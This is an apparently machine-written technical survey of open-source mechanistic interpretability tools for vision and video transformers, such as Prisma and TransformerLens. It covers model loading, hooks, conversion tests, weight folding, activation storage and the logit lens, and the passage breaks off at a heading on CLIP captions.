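# Open-source toolkits for mechanistic interpretability of vision and video models

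## Vision transformers and the aims of mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network computes by examining and changing its activations, the vectors it produces between input and output. Researchers developed most of the current methods and software on language models, but a smaller set of open-source tools supports the same work on image and video models. Most of those models are vision transformers (ViTs), which split an image into square patches and process them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes the toolkit of the same name as a common interface to more than 75 image and video models.

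### One image through a ViT-B/32

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the ViT, which applies the transformer to images with as few changes as possible. In ViT-B/32, B stands for the "Base" size and 32 is the width of a patch in pixels. An image of height H and width W gives HW/P² patches of width P, so a 224 × 224 image with 32-pixel patches gives 49, in a 7 × 7 grid. Each patch holds 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values, which a learned matrix maps to a vector of 768 numbers, the patch token. The model places another learned vector, the CLS token, before the 49 patch tokens. The CLS token starts the same for every image and gathers information from the whole image as it passes through the layers. The model also adds a learned position vector to each token, because attention alone ignores order. These vectors don't indicate which patches are neighbours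 when training starts, so the model learns the grid's layout from data.

The 50 vectors then go through 12 layers, each with an attention step and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) step. Attention moves information between tokens. For every token, each of its 12 heads computes weights over all 50 tokens and uses them to take a weighted average of vectors derived from those tokens, so one head's attention pattern for one image is a 50-by-50 table. The MLP processes each token separately. It expands the token's 768 numbers to 3,072 hidden units, applies a non-linear function and maps the result back to 768 numbers. A transformer's "neurons" are usually these hidden units.

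The attention and MLP steps each add their output to a token's vector rather than overwriting it. If z is the token's vector and LN is a normalisation that rescales it, a layer computes z′ = z + Attention(LN(z)) and then z″ = z′ + MLP(LN(z′)), where the attention term also draws on the other tokens. The running sum is called the residual stream. After 12 layers, a token's vector is its starting value plus 12 attention outputs and 12 MLP outputs, 25 terms in all. Researchers can inspect or delete any one term, or replace it with the same term from another image, and much of the software relies on this decomposition.

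After the last layer, the model normalises the CLS vector and passes it to an output head, which returns one score for each of the 1,000 classes in the ImageNet dataset. The model does not use the last layer's 49 patch vectors, so information in the patches affects the scores only if attention has already moved it to the CLS token.

### What the models learn to do

Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained their ViTs on labelled images to output class scores. Other groups have kept the architecture almost unchanged but trained it on different tasks.

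*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) introduced CLIP, which consists of an image encoder and a text encoder trained together on 400 million image-text pairs. For a batch of N pairs, training raises the cosine similarity of the N true pairings and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. The batch size was 32,768, which gives about a billion pairings per batch. The ViT-B/32 version outputs a 512-dimensional embedding. To classify an image, CLIP embeds the names of the candidate classes with the text encoder and picks the one closest to the image's embedding.

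DINO is trained without labels or text. In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) trained a "student" network to match the output of a "teacher" whose weights are a moving average of the student's own. The student receives large and small crops of an image, while the teacher receives only the large ones, and the outputs are matched across different crops. Both networks could achieve this by giving the same output for every image, so the method centres and sharpens the teacher's output to prevent it. After training, users take the vector that the ViT itself produces, without the extra layers used for matching. Its successor, *DINOv3* (Siméoni, 2025), scales up the data and the model and adds a remedy for patch-level features that degrade over long training.

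Video encoders work on tubelets, small blocks of pixels that span a few frames, and they differ in the same way.

- ViViT, from Arnab, Dehghani and colleagues (2021), in *ViViT*, is a supervised classifier of video clips that starts from the weights of a pretrained image model.
- VideoMAE, from Tong, Song and colleagues (2022), in *VideoMAE*, hides 90 to 95 per cent of a clip and learns to reconstruct the missing pixels. Neighbouring frames are so alike that a model could copy a hidden patch from the next frame, so the mask covers the same positions in every frame. On Something-Something V2, a dataset of actions that depend on motion, this gave 69.6% accuracy, against 68.3% for a random mask of the same size. The reconstruction comes from a small decoder, and the encoder is a plain ViT.
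- V-JEPA also hides parts of the clip, but it predicts the representation of the missing parts and leaves their pixels alone. In the second version, from Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, the targets come from a moving average of the encoder, and the encoder outputs one vector per token. The training data ran to more than a million hours of video. Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026), in *V-JEPA 2.1*, extended the loss to the visible tokens as well as the hidden ones.

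These choices matter for interpretability because they determine which behaviour a researcher can explain. With a supervised classifier it can be the score for "banana", and with CLIP the similarity to a caption. DINO and V-JEPA return unlabelled vectors, so a researcher has to add a readout to get a behaviour to explain. Caron and colleagues classified each image by its nearest neighbours among labelled images, which gave 78.3% accuracy on ImageNet with a small ViT. Assran and colleagues trained a four-layer attention-based classifier on top of the frozen encoder. Findings about such a model depend partly on the readout, and a more powerful readout makes its contribution harder to separate from the encoder's.

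The training objective also affects what researchers can find inside a model. Assran and colleagues argue that predicting representations lets V-JEPA ignore unpredictable detail, such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree, which a model that predicts pixels has to attend to. If they are right, when researchers fail to find some fine detail inside V-JEPA, the reason may be the model's training more than their search method.

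### Features, circuits and superposition

The field's vocabulary comes largely from work on image networks. *Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020) proposed that neural networks contain meaningful features, that interpretable circuits connect these features, and that similar features and circuits appear in different models. A feature now usually means a direction in activation space that represents one property of the input, such as fur or a vertical edge. A circuit is a small part of the computation that is enough to produce a given behaviour, such as raising the score for "dog" in response to evidence of ears and a snout.

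Some neurons come close to representing a single feature, which makes them convenient to study, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One example, listed in the newsletter Dynamically Typed's summary of the *Distill* article *Zoom In*, is neurons that mix cars with dogs.

The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions. A 768-dimensional space can hold only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold far more that are nearly perpendicular. In the smallest example, two neurons represent three features, A, B and C, whose directions lie 120 degrees apart. The reading for each feature is the projection of the activation onto that feature's direction. When only A is present, at strength 1, the readings are 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, and setting negative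 values to zero removes the error. When A and B are both present at strength 1, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. The scheme therefore works well as long as features seldom occur together, and most properties of images, such as containing a trombone or a lighthouse, are rare enough for that.

The same example explains the puzzling neurons. If A lies along the first neuron's axis, the second neuron's value doesn't change with A but rises with B and falls with C, so it depends on two properties at once. The network still stores B and C in an orderly way, but in directions that don't line up with the axes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that the architecture fixes the axes while training determines the feature directions. It adds that frequent features may need cleaner directions than rare ones.

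*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated superposition in small artificial networks and then looked for signs of it in other networks. In InceptionV1, an older convolutional image network, the share of polysemantic neurons grows with depth. This is consistent with superposition, since a late feature such as a floppy ear is rarer than an early one such as an edge. The paper treats superposition as likely to occur in real networks, but it is much less certain that the neat geometry of the toy cases carries over. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) raises a more basic doubt about whether a feature is a single direction, and treats superposition as one possible cause of polysemantic neurons among others.

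Researchers have worked on the assumption that features are directions, searched for those directions and compared them with neurons. A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), reports that many of the features found are substantially closer to a single meaning than neurons are, and that some of them affect what the model does. These findings are decent support for the search, but they don't show that the directions are the model's own units or that the search finds them all. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary.

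### Observation and intervention

Evidence for a claim about a feature or circuit can come from observation or intervention. In observation, the researcher runs images through the model and looks for patterns in the activations, such as a direction that is strong on patches of fur. Training a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input, is also observation. In intervention, the researcher changes an activation partway through the run and measures the effect on the output. The researcher can remove a component's contribution (ablation), copy in an activation from a run on another image (activation patching), or strengthen or weaken a direction (steering).

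DINO illustrates the limits of observing a model without intervening on it. Caron and colleagues plotted where the CLS token attends in the last layer and found that the maps trace the outlines of objects, although the model was trained without outlines or labels. The last layer clearly has access to information about object boundaries. But networks can carry information that no later layer uses, so attention maps alone can't show whether DINO's output depends on it. Testing that requires changing the attention and checking whether the output changes.

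Intervening on a component by setting its activation to zero may give the next layer an input that no real image produces. A drop in accuracy then reflects both the unusual input and the loss of the component. Replacing the activation with its average over many images is a milder change, but the average can also be a value that never occurs.

### From image networks to language models and back

*Zoom In* and the related Circuits articles studied convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters across an image, and found structures such as curve detectors by examining the weights between neurons. By the end of 2021, researchers had shifted their focus to text. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) studied transformer language models, which were then coming into wide use in systems such as GPT-3.

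Shared software and released weights accumulated for language models. Joseph and colleagues list TransformerLens for circuit analysis, NNsight for interventions, SAELens for training sparse autoencoders, and Gemma Scope, a public set of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. Meanwhile, researchers studying vision models relied mostly on other techniques, such as plotting attention or synthesising images that activate a chosen unit. Joseph and colleagues attribute part of the lag in vision to missing tools and weights. They do not test this explanation, and they have an interest in it because they built such tools, but it is plausible for a field in which each group had to write its own code to access a model's internals. Sonia Joseph, working with Neel Nanda, released a first version of Prisma in 2024. It was modelled on TransformerLens and could already load a video transformer.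 The version in the 2025 paper added support for training sparse autoencoders.

Image models come from several public collections whose code uses different names for the same internal vector. An interpretability toolkit gives each point in the computation one name across all of them and lets the user attach a hook there, a function that reads or replaces the activation as the model runs. An experiment written for CLIP can then run on DINO with few changes.

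The software also handles storage. Saving the residual stream of a ViT-B/32 once per layer produces 50 × 768 × 12 = 460,800 numbers per image. At four bytes each, the 1.3 million images of ImageNet would fill about 2.4 terabytes, so the software has to let researchers save only the layers and tokens they need, or recompute activations on demand.

Joseph and colleagues released more than 80 sets of pretrained weights for sparse autoencoders and related networks, covering every layer of the base-size CLIP and DINO models. Other groups can use these dictionaries without training their own, and can check one another's claims about a feature on the same dictionary. But studies that rely on a shared dictionary also inherit its faults, and all of them will miss any direction it lacks.

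## Choosing a toolkit and loading a model

A published vision model comes as a file of weights and code written for training and prediction. Before any experiment, a researcher has to make the model's activations readable and replaceable without changing what it computes. Toolkits do this either by copying the weights into their own standard model or by wrapping the original code, and the two designs fail in different ways.

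### Prisma's HookedViT

Prisma copies a model's weights into its central class, HookedViT, a single implementation of the vision transformer with a named hook point at each step. The names come from TransformerLens. For example, `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` is the residual stream after block 5 (the sixth block, counting from zero), and `blocks.5.attn.hook_z` holds each attention head's weighted average before the layer combines the heads.

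Prisma's model registry draws on three public collections, which are timm (a library of PyTorch image models), OpenCLIP (an open reimplementation of CLIP) and Hugging Face. These collections store equivalent weights in different shapes, so Prisma converts them to the TransformerLens format. In timm's ViT-B/32, one 2,304 × 768 matrix holds the query, key and value weights for all 12 heads in a layer. TransformerLens uses a separate 768 × 64 matrix for each head's query, key and value weights, so the converter must split the timm matrix into 36 pieces and put them in the right order. If the order is wrong, the model still runs, because the pieces all have the same shape.

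Sonia Joseph, in *[Feature] Model Adapting Overhaul*, a development thread, describes the two files that do this work. `model_loader.py` loads the configuration and the weights, and `model_config_registry.py` supplies settings that the published configuration lacks, such as the number of heads or whether to normalise the output. The shapes of the weights don't determine these settings, since a 768-wide layer could have 12 heads of 64 numbers or 6 heads of 128. Joseph asked contributors to run an automated test on each converted model that compares its output with the original's. At that point some models were failing, and the V-JEPA family still needed converting. A model's presence in the registry is therefore weaker evidence of a correct conversion than a passed test.

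Installing Prisma with pip, Python's package installer, may give a version too old for recent tutorials. The project's README, Joseph's *Vision Transformer (ViT) Prisma Library*, offers a stable package through pip and a newer, less tested version from source. *Vit-prisma*, a listing by Safety, a company that scans Python packages, shows that the newest pip release in April 2025 was still version 0.1.4, from March 2024. That release predates Prisma's support for sparse autoencoders. Safety also reproduces the release notes for version 0.1.0, which describe it as a snapshot from before the rebuild around hooks. The package documentation, *ViT Prisma* (Joseph, 2023), uses a class from that period, BaseViT. Anyone following a recent tutorial should check which version they have, and a study that installs from source should record the exact commit, because Prisma's code has changed so much.

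Two further parts of Prisma build on HookedViT. HookedSAEViT attaches a sparse autoencoder at a hook point, and the rest of the model runs on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activation. The autoencoder's latents become hook points too, so a researcher can switch one off and see how the output changes. Prisma also connects to ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), a program that removes connections between components one at a time and keeps those that matter for a chosen behaviour. ACDC needs separate access to each head's inputs and outputs, which is easier to provide when every model has the same internal layout.

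The released dictionaries use the same naming system. One model card, *CLIP Sparse Autoencoder Checkpoint*, lists the model as `open-clip:laion/CLIP-ViT-B-32-DataComp.XL-s13B-b90K`, the layer as 11 and the hook as `hook_resid_post`, which together specify where to attach the autoencoder. Its dictionary has 49,152 entries, 64 for each of the 768 input dimensions. The encoder and decoder matrices together have about 75 million parameters, nearly as many as the vision encoder. The card states that training used only the CLS token. The dictionary is therefore unsuited to patch tokens from the same layer, although the code would accept them because they have the same width.

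In September 2025, Prisma's Hugging Face page listed 372 models, many more than the 80-odd sets of sparse-coder weights in the 2025 release. The list also includes small ViTs and, judging by the names, individual runs from hyperparameter sweeps. A sweep normally includes poor settings as well as good ones, so a user should choose a dictionary by its model card. *A suite of Vision Sparse Autoencoders* offers eight dictionaries for a larger CLIP model, ViT-L/14, with a pip package to load them.

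### Small models for practice

Prisma's README also lists 17 toy ViTs of one to four layers. Eight classify ImageNet photographs with 16-pixel patches, and eight classify white shapes on black backgrounds from the synthetic dataset dSprites. Four models in each group have no MLPs. The remaining model is a three-layer ImageNet model with 32-pixel patches. Yash Vadi and Praneet Suresh trained all 17, and the ImageNet models come with checkpoints saved during training so that researchers can study when a mechanism appears.

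| Layers | ImageNet, with MLPs | ImageNet, attention only | dSprites, with MLPs | dSprites, attention only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 11% | 53.5% | 45.9% |
| 2 | 23% | 16% | 99.6% | 68.5% |
| 3 | 28% | 17% | 100% | 77.4% |
| 4 | 33% | 17% | 100% | 99.1% |

On ImageNet, extra layers help much more when they include MLPs. Accuracy doubles from one layer to four in the models with MLPs, but hardly changes after the second layer in the attention-only models. The dSprites models allow cleaner experiments. One layer with an MLP classifies about half the shapes correctly and two layers classify nearly all of them, so a researcher can study what the second layer adds. The four-layer attention-only model is useful because its output is a linear function of the patches once its attention weights and normalisation factors are fixed, which lets a researcher trace each patch's contribution exactly.

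The 32-pixel model uses large patches so that a browser can draw its attention patterns interactively. Each head's pattern has 2,500 entries, compared with 38,809 for the 197 tokens that 16-pixel patches produce. The 32-pixel model reaches 22% accuracy, and the three-layer model with smaller patches reaches 28%. The two came from different training runs, so patch size may not explain the whole gap.

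These models are good for learning the tools and for testing a new method where the answer is easy to check. They are poor evidence about CLIP or DINO, because even the best ImageNet model misclassifies two images in three and may lack mechanisms that a 12-layer model relies on.

### Caching and replacing an activation

In the code below, `model` is a loaded HookedViT and `images` is a batch of preprocessed images. The calls follow TransformerLens' *The Hook System*, whose conventions Prisma keeps. The first example runs the model and saves one activation:

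```python
name = "blocks.5.hook_resid_post"
output, cache = model.run_with_cache(images, names_filter=name)
resid = cache[name]        # images x 50 tokens x 768 numbers
cls = resid[:, 0]          # the CLS token comes first
patches = resid[:, 1:]     # the 49 patch tokens
```

Without `names_filter`, the call saves every activation in the model, which soon fills a graphics card's memory. The token order is worth checking for each model because some recent encoders place extra learned tokens, called registers, between the CLS token and the patches. For these models, code that assumes the patches start at position 1 would shift the whole image grid.

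To replace an activation, the user writes a function that receives it and returns a new one. Joseph's main demonstration notebook changes a classifier's prediction from tabby cat to Border collie by patching. A single head is enough for the switch, head 4 in layer 11, at the CLS position:

```python
name = "blocks.11.attn.hook_z"
_, cache = model.run_with_cache(collie, names_filter=name)

def swap(z, hook):         # z: images x tokens x heads x 64
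    z[:, 0, 4, :] = cache[name][:, 0, 4, :]
    return z

output = model.run_with_hooks(cat, fwd_hooks=[(name, swap)])
```

The model first runs on the dog image, and the cache stores the heads' outputs. The model then runs on the cat image, where `swap` overwrites 64 numbers at the named point with the cached values from the dog image, and the rest of the computation uses the new values.

`run_with_hooks` removes its hooks when the run ends. Hooks that a user adds by hand stay attached until someone removes them, so an ablation from one experiment can carry over into the next. In a notebook, where cells can run in any order, this can easily make results impossible to reproduce. A quick way to catch leftover hooks is to record the model's output on one fixed image at the start of a session and check before each new experiment that it hasn't changed.

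### Rewriting the model or wrapping it

TransformerLens has now dropped the design that Prisma took from it, in which developers had to fit every architecture into one shared implementation. Experiments written once then worked on every model, but according to *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026), each new architecture took a lot of work, any departure from the Hugging Face version could introduce bugs, and support fell behind the models people wanted to study. The new system, TransformerBridge, runs the original Hugging Face code. For each architecture, a short adapter records which module is the attention step, which is the MLP and so on, and attaches hooks with uniform names.

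The change widened coverage. Version 2.0 supported about two dozen model families, and version 3.0 launched in April 2026 with 48 architectures and around 9,000 models. Larson also planned a tool that would use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to draft adapters. Later in 2026, a single batch of changes co-authored by Claude Fable 5 added more than twenty adapters. As adapters get easier to write, checking them takes up a larger share of the work.

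A second advantage of wrapping is that many wrapped models match the Hugging Face output exactly. A rewritten model usually doesn't, even when it is correct, because it adds the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding.

Wrappers can still introduce errors inside the model. Fast attention code often computes its result in one fused operation, without producing the table of attention weights that researchers want to read. The wrapper has to recompute attention with its own code to expose the table, and that code can be wrong. TransformerLens's developers found such an error with ERNIE 4.5, a language model from Baidu. The model encodes a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers, and the wrapper paired them differently from the original. Some output scores were off by as much as 13.6. DINOv3 also encodes position by rotation, so vision researchers have reason to check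 for the same fault. Another bug left the wrappers permanently in training mode. Dropout, which randomly zeroes some values during training, therefore stayed active in the recomputed attention, and the same input could give different outputs on two runs.

For vision, the more serious limit of TransformerLens is that its hooks and checks don't fully cover image encoders. It supports many vision-language models, which pass the output of an image encoder to a language model. Its *gemma3_multimodal module* has separate entries for the image encoder of Google's Gemma 3, the projection into the language model and the language model itself. For LLaVA, an open vision-language model, the *clip_vision_encoder module* gives access to the CLIP encoder down to the level of its embeddings, stack of layers and normalisation steps. In the adapter for Microsoft's Florence-2, the image encoder is a single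 component with no hooks inside it. The component tests also skip image encoders, because they feed each component inputs shaped like text, and several of the exact matches that the developers report for these models cover only the text path. A good verification score for a vision-language model is therefore weak evidence that its image encoder is correctly hooked. The developers have since checked a few stand-alone ViTs, which makes TransformerLens a real alternative to Prisma for those models.

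A standard implementation still has considerable advantages for an ordinary ViT. Each head has its own weight matrices, in the same place in every model, so circuit-finding code can use them without special cases. The architecture also varies less between CLIP, DINO and a supervised classifier than it does across the language models that the old TransformerLens struggled to support. For circuit work on those encoders, Prisma's approach seems better, provided that the converted model passes the comparison test below. For a recently released model, or one with an unusual attention step, wrapping is safer because a mistake in the wrapper is more likely to affect one hook than the whole model.

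### Other tools

Both designs use the hooks built into PyTorch, the library behind most of these models. TransformerLens gives the hooks fixed names and removes them automatically. A few lines of plain PyTorch are enough for a single measurement on one model, such as saving the output of layer 6, and they avoid the risk of errors from converting the model. Plain PyTorch becomes tedious when an experiment needs individual attention heads or has to run on several models that name their modules differently.

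| Tool | How it works | Use for vision |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch hooks | Attach a function to a module of the original code | Any model; the user finds the module names and separates the heads |
| NNsight | Wraps any PyTorch model; the user writes changes inside a tracing block | Any model; names follow the original code |
| TransformerLens 3 | Wraps Hugging Face models through adapters | Many vision-language models and a few plain ViTs |
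| Prisma | Copies weights into HookedViT | Image and video transformers, with sparse autoencoders and circuit tools |
| SAELens | Trains and loads sparse autoencoders | Built around text; image activations need extra code |
| Overcomplete | Learns dictionaries from activations | Made for vision; offers sparse autoencoders and older factorisation methods |
| saev | Saves ViT activations to disk, then trains sparse autoencoders | Made for vision; includes tools for browsing latents |
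| VLM-Lens | Extracts the outputs of chosen layers through a configuration file | Vision-language models, mainly for probing and comparison |

The tools in the table mostly serve different purposes. NNsight and PyTorch hooks give access to a model and leave the analysis to the user. SAELens, Overcomplete and saev mostly train dictionaries on activations, which a researcher can collect with another tool. VLM-Lens is suited to testing whether twenty vision-language models all represent colour at some layer, but less suited to tracing how one of them computes it.

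Combining tools is harder because they can use different names for the same hook. The hook named `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` in Prisma and the old TransformerLens is named `blocks.5.hook_out` in TransformerBridge. TransformerLens can switch the old names back on, but Larson lists these aliases among the things that version 4 might drop. If a paper gives only a hook name, without the library and version, its results may be hard to reproduce in two years.

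Maintenance deserves as much weight as features. TransformerLens has a published roadmap and a lead maintainer who took over in February 2026. Many research tools depend on one laboratory or one doctoral student and get no updates after the project ends. That matters little for a finished experiment with pinned versions, but more for someone who wants to use models released next year.

### Testing the loaded model

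The basic test passes the same image tensor through the original and the converted model and compares the outputs. For the CLIP model named on the card above, the original comes from OpenCLIP:

```python
import torch, open_clip

original, _, preprocess = open_clip.create_model_and_transforms(
    "ViT-B-32", pretrained="datacomp_xl_s13b_b90k")
original.eval(); model.eval()

with torch.no_grad():
    a = original.encode_image(images)
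    b = model(images)

print((a - b).abs().max())
print(torch.cosine_similarity(a, b).min())
```

With 32-bit numbers, the largest difference should be tiny compared with the values. If the cosine similarity is 1 but the values differ, the two vectors differ only in length, probably because one model normalises its output and the other does not. Output normalisation is one of the settings that Prisma's registry has to supply by hand. If the cosine similarity is well below 1, the weights or the architecture are wrong.

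Small conversion errors are the most troublesome, because the model may still classify most images correctly. For example, OpenAI trained its original CLIP models with an approximation to GELU, the usual MLP non-linearity. At an input of −2, GELU gives −0.046 and the approximation gives −0.064, so a converter that uses the wrong one introduces a small error in every hidden unit of every layer. CLIP also has a normalisation step before its first block, which the original ViT lacks, and a converter written for plain ViTs could leave it out. Comparing the activations of the original and converted models layer by layer can locate such errors. If the activations agree up to block 3 and differ after block 4, the fault is in block 4.

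Running the test twice on the same batch is a useful check. If the same model gives different outputs, dropout or some other source of randomness is still on.

#### Preprocessing

The comparison can't detect wrong preprocessing, because both models receive the same wrong tensor and produce matching outputs. Before an image enters a ViT, the code resizes and crops it, scales its pixels to between 0 and 1, subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation. The constants differ between models. Many ImageNet models use a mean of 0.485 and a standard deviation of 0.229 for the red channel, while many of timm's ViTs use 0.5 for both. A white pixel's red value becomes (1 − 0.485)/0.229 = 2.25 under the first scheme and 1 under the second. A ViT trained with the second scheme but given images preprocessed with the first receives them at more than twice the contrast used in training. It will often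 still classify the object correctly, so a quick check of the predictions may not reveal the mistake, even though it distorts every activation.

Taking the preprocessing from the same source as the weights fixes this. OpenCLIP's *Loading models* shows that the library's loading call returns the matching transform together with the model. This transform is the `preprocess` in the code above. For a second test, the researcher runs a few thousand labelled image files through the whole pipeline and compares the accuracy with the published figure. If the tensor comparison has passed but the accuracy is several points too low, this suggests a fault in the preprocessing or the labels.

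#### Layer-norm folding

Some libraries also change the weights on purpose. A layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a token's vector and divides by its standard deviation, giving x̂, and then applies a learned scale γ and shift β. The next step multiplies the result by a matrix W and adds a bias b. Because everything after the division is linear, the scale and shift can move into the next layer:

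W(γ ⊙ x̂ + β) + b = (W · diag(γ)) x̂ + (Wβ + b)

⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication, and diag(γ) is the diagonal matrix with γ on its diagonal. Folding replaces W with W · diag(γ) and b with Wβ + b, which leaves the output unchanged apart from rounding.

Folding makes it easier to measure how much each component contributes to the output. To find what one attention head adds to the score for "banana", a researcher divides the head's output by the normalisation factor, then multiplies it by the "banana" row of the output head's weights. With raw weights, this calculation leaves out γ, so each of the 768 entries gets the wrong weight. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* therefore recommends processed weights for the logit lens and for attributing output scores to components. A researcher can also keep the raw weights and multiply by γ explicitly. TransformerLens used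 to fold by default but now leaves the weights as published unless the user asks, so the same analysis can give different results before and after an upgrade.

Two related adjustments often accompany folding. One removes the mean from everything that components write to the residual stream, which is harmless when every component that reads from the stream subtracts the mean anyway. The other subtracts the average output score from every score. This default is safe for language models and classifiers because subtracting a constant from every score doesn't change the probabilities. But it can break an image-text model such as CLIP, whose output is an embedding. For example, an image embedding of (3, 1) and a text embedding of (1, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.89. Subtracting the image embedding's mean gives (1, −1), and the similarity drops to 0.

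Weight processing can also affect the inputs to a sparse autoencoder. Folding alone leaves the residual stream unchanged, but removing the mean shifts it, so an autoencoder trained on the unshifted stream receives inputs unlike those it was trained on. The output comparison would pass in both cases, so a better check is to run the released autoencoder on a sample of images and compare its statistics with those on its card. The CLIP card above gives an L0 of 64, so if about 300 latents are active on a typical CLS token, the activations probably differ from those used in training. The cause may be the weight processing, the preprocessing, the wrong layer or the wrong token.

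### Storing activations or recomputing them

Training a probe or a sparse autoencoder requires activations from many images, and the researcher has to decide whether to save them. One layer of ViT-B/32 produces 50 tokens × 768 numbers × 4 bytes, or about 154 kilobytes, per image. For ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, that comes to about 197 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary drive. Saving all 12 layers takes about 2.4 terabytes. Using 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones halves the size but loses some precision. Keeping only the CLS token reduces one layer to about 4 gigabytes at 32 bits.

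CLIP ViT-L/14 represents each image as 257 tokens of 1,024 numbers each, so storing one layer's activations takes about 1.05 megabytes per image, nearly seven times as much as for the smaller model. *A suite of Vision Sparse Autoencoders* trained each of its eight autoencoders on 1.2 billion such tokens. Storing those tokens at four bytes per number would take about 4.9 terabytes per autoencoder.

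The alternative is to compute activations during training. The model processes a batch of images, the autoencoder trains on the resulting activations, and the program then discards them. This needs almost no disk space, but every new training run has to decode the images and run the model again. Storing activations is worthwhile when a researcher wants to train many autoencoders on one layer, for example to compare ten sparsity settings. A drive that reads 2 gigabytes a second can load all 197 gigabytes of the layer's activations in under two minutes. Prisma supports both methods, while saev is built around stored activations.

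The choice between storing activations and computing them on the fly also affects the order of the training data. The 49 patches of one photograph resemble one another, so a batch made from a few whole images is much less varied than its size implies. With a stored layer, the program can draw tokens from anywhere in the dataset. When it computes on the fly, it can only mix the tokens it holds in memory, so a larger buffer gives better mixing. But stored activations fix one crop of each image, whereas recomputing allows a new random crop on every pass. If the weights, the preprocessing or the folding are wrong, the stored files will be wrong too, so the tests should come before storing the 197 gigabytes.

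## Reading intermediate layers and attention heads

A cached activation is a list of 768 unlabelled numbers. In language models, researchers often interpret such a vector by applying the model's final output head to it. This method, called the logit lens, gives every word or word fragment in the vocabulary a logit, which is a raw score that the model has not yet turned into a probability. Image encoders have no vocabulary, so researchers use class labels, captions or generated pictures instead.

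### The logit lens in a classifier

In a supervised ViT, the class head takes the place of the vocabulary. If z is a token's vector after some layer, the lens computes

logits = W · LN(z) + b

where LN is the model's final normalisation and W and b are the head's weights and biases. W has one row of 768 numbers per class, so each score measures how far the normalised vector points along that class's row. At the CLS token after the last layer, this is the model's ordinary output. But the formula accepts any token at any layer. Applied after the sixth layer, it gives the output that the model would produce without its last six layers.

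Training applies the classification head only to the final CLS token, so its output for patch tokens may not be meaningful. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, tested seven ViTs on five images per class. In the last layer of ViT-B/32, the head ranked the correct class first for 60.73% of patch tokens. When the researchers removed attention between patches, the share fell to 0.12%, about the same as guessing among 1,000 classes, which shows that the patches get this information from one another. Removing attention between the patches and the CLS token made no difference to the patches.

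Prisma's emoji logit lens applies the same calculation to all 49 patches and draws each patch's top class as an emoji. Joseph's *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* gives the example of a cat sitting in a toilet. In the last layer, the top class is cat for the cat's patches and toilet for the toilet's patches. The emojis roughly segment the image, although the model learned from only one label per image.

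Class readings from individual image patches can be a very rough guide to where an object is. Vilas and colleagues compared these readings with hand-drawn object outlines and found that 71.91% of the patches on an object read as its class, but so did 56.24% of the background patches. After they removed the object's patches from the input, 38.68% of the background patches still read as the missing object. A background patch can therefore read as "zebra" because it has taken in information from zebra patches, or because zebras often appear in grassland.

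Reading the same image at every layer shows where a class first appears. In Joseph's cat image, the residual stream reads as a dog at the input to block 9 (counting from zero) and as a cat only at the input to block 10. The model may identify an animal first and its species later, but the dog reading may also come from ImageNet's mix of classes. About 120 of them are dog breeds and only five are domestic cats, so a vector that carries little more than "furry animal" will probably score highest on some dog.

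Comparisons between models need similar care. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, fine-tuned ViT-B/16 on blurred photographs, which raised its accuracy on new blurred images from 64.9% to as much as 75.3%. After fine-tuning, the correct class also ranked first in the CLS reading at an earlier layer. The model may be recognizing the class earlier, but fine-tuning can also change the classification head, and a head better suited to the middle layers would produce the same result.

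### Why early layers and fixed labels mislead

The lens shows little at the start of the network because no token has yet gathered information from the rest of the image. A few layers later, the information may be there in a form that the output head can't use. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that in language models, an early residual stream may hold positional information in directions that the output matrix doesn't respond to.

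Intermediate layers are also harder to read in vision models. Many language models use the same matrix to turn words into vectors and final vectors back into words, so even the first layer can be partly read in terms of output words. Vilas and colleagues point out that a ViT lacks this link because its input matrix handles pixels and its output matrix handles classes.

The classification head returns a top class even for a vector it can't decode. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that readings from the early layers of language models mostly favour words outside the 1,000 most frequent, probably because the vocabulary contains so many such words.

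The tuned lens, also from language models, corrects each layer's reading with a learned matrix and offset, trained to bring the reading as close as possible to the model's final output. Joseph listed a tuned lens for ViTs as an open problem. Results on image tokens inside language models are discouraging. In *LatentLens* (2026), the tuned lens did worse than the plain lens on three of the four model pairs and made 1.8 percentage points more of the tokens interpretable on the fourth.

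Another drawback of trained readouts is that their scores may not reliably indicate which patches matter to the model's decision. Vilas and colleagues found this with linear probes, even though the probes often identified the class better than the lens did in inner layers.

Even in late layers, the lens can only return one of the available labels. Joseph's lens labels the children in one photograph "abaya", a long robe. ImageNet has no class for children, and Joseph suggests that their ethnicity may have influenced the label. This points to a possible bias, but it is weak evidence that the model confuses children with clothing. A missing label does not explain why the centre of a green apple reads as "bagel", because ImageNet has a class for green apples (Granny Smith). A patch can also have several correct descriptions. A yellow patch on a goldfinch could be "yellow", "goldfinch" or "bird",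 but ImageNet has no labels for colours or for birds in general.

### Captions as labels for CLIP

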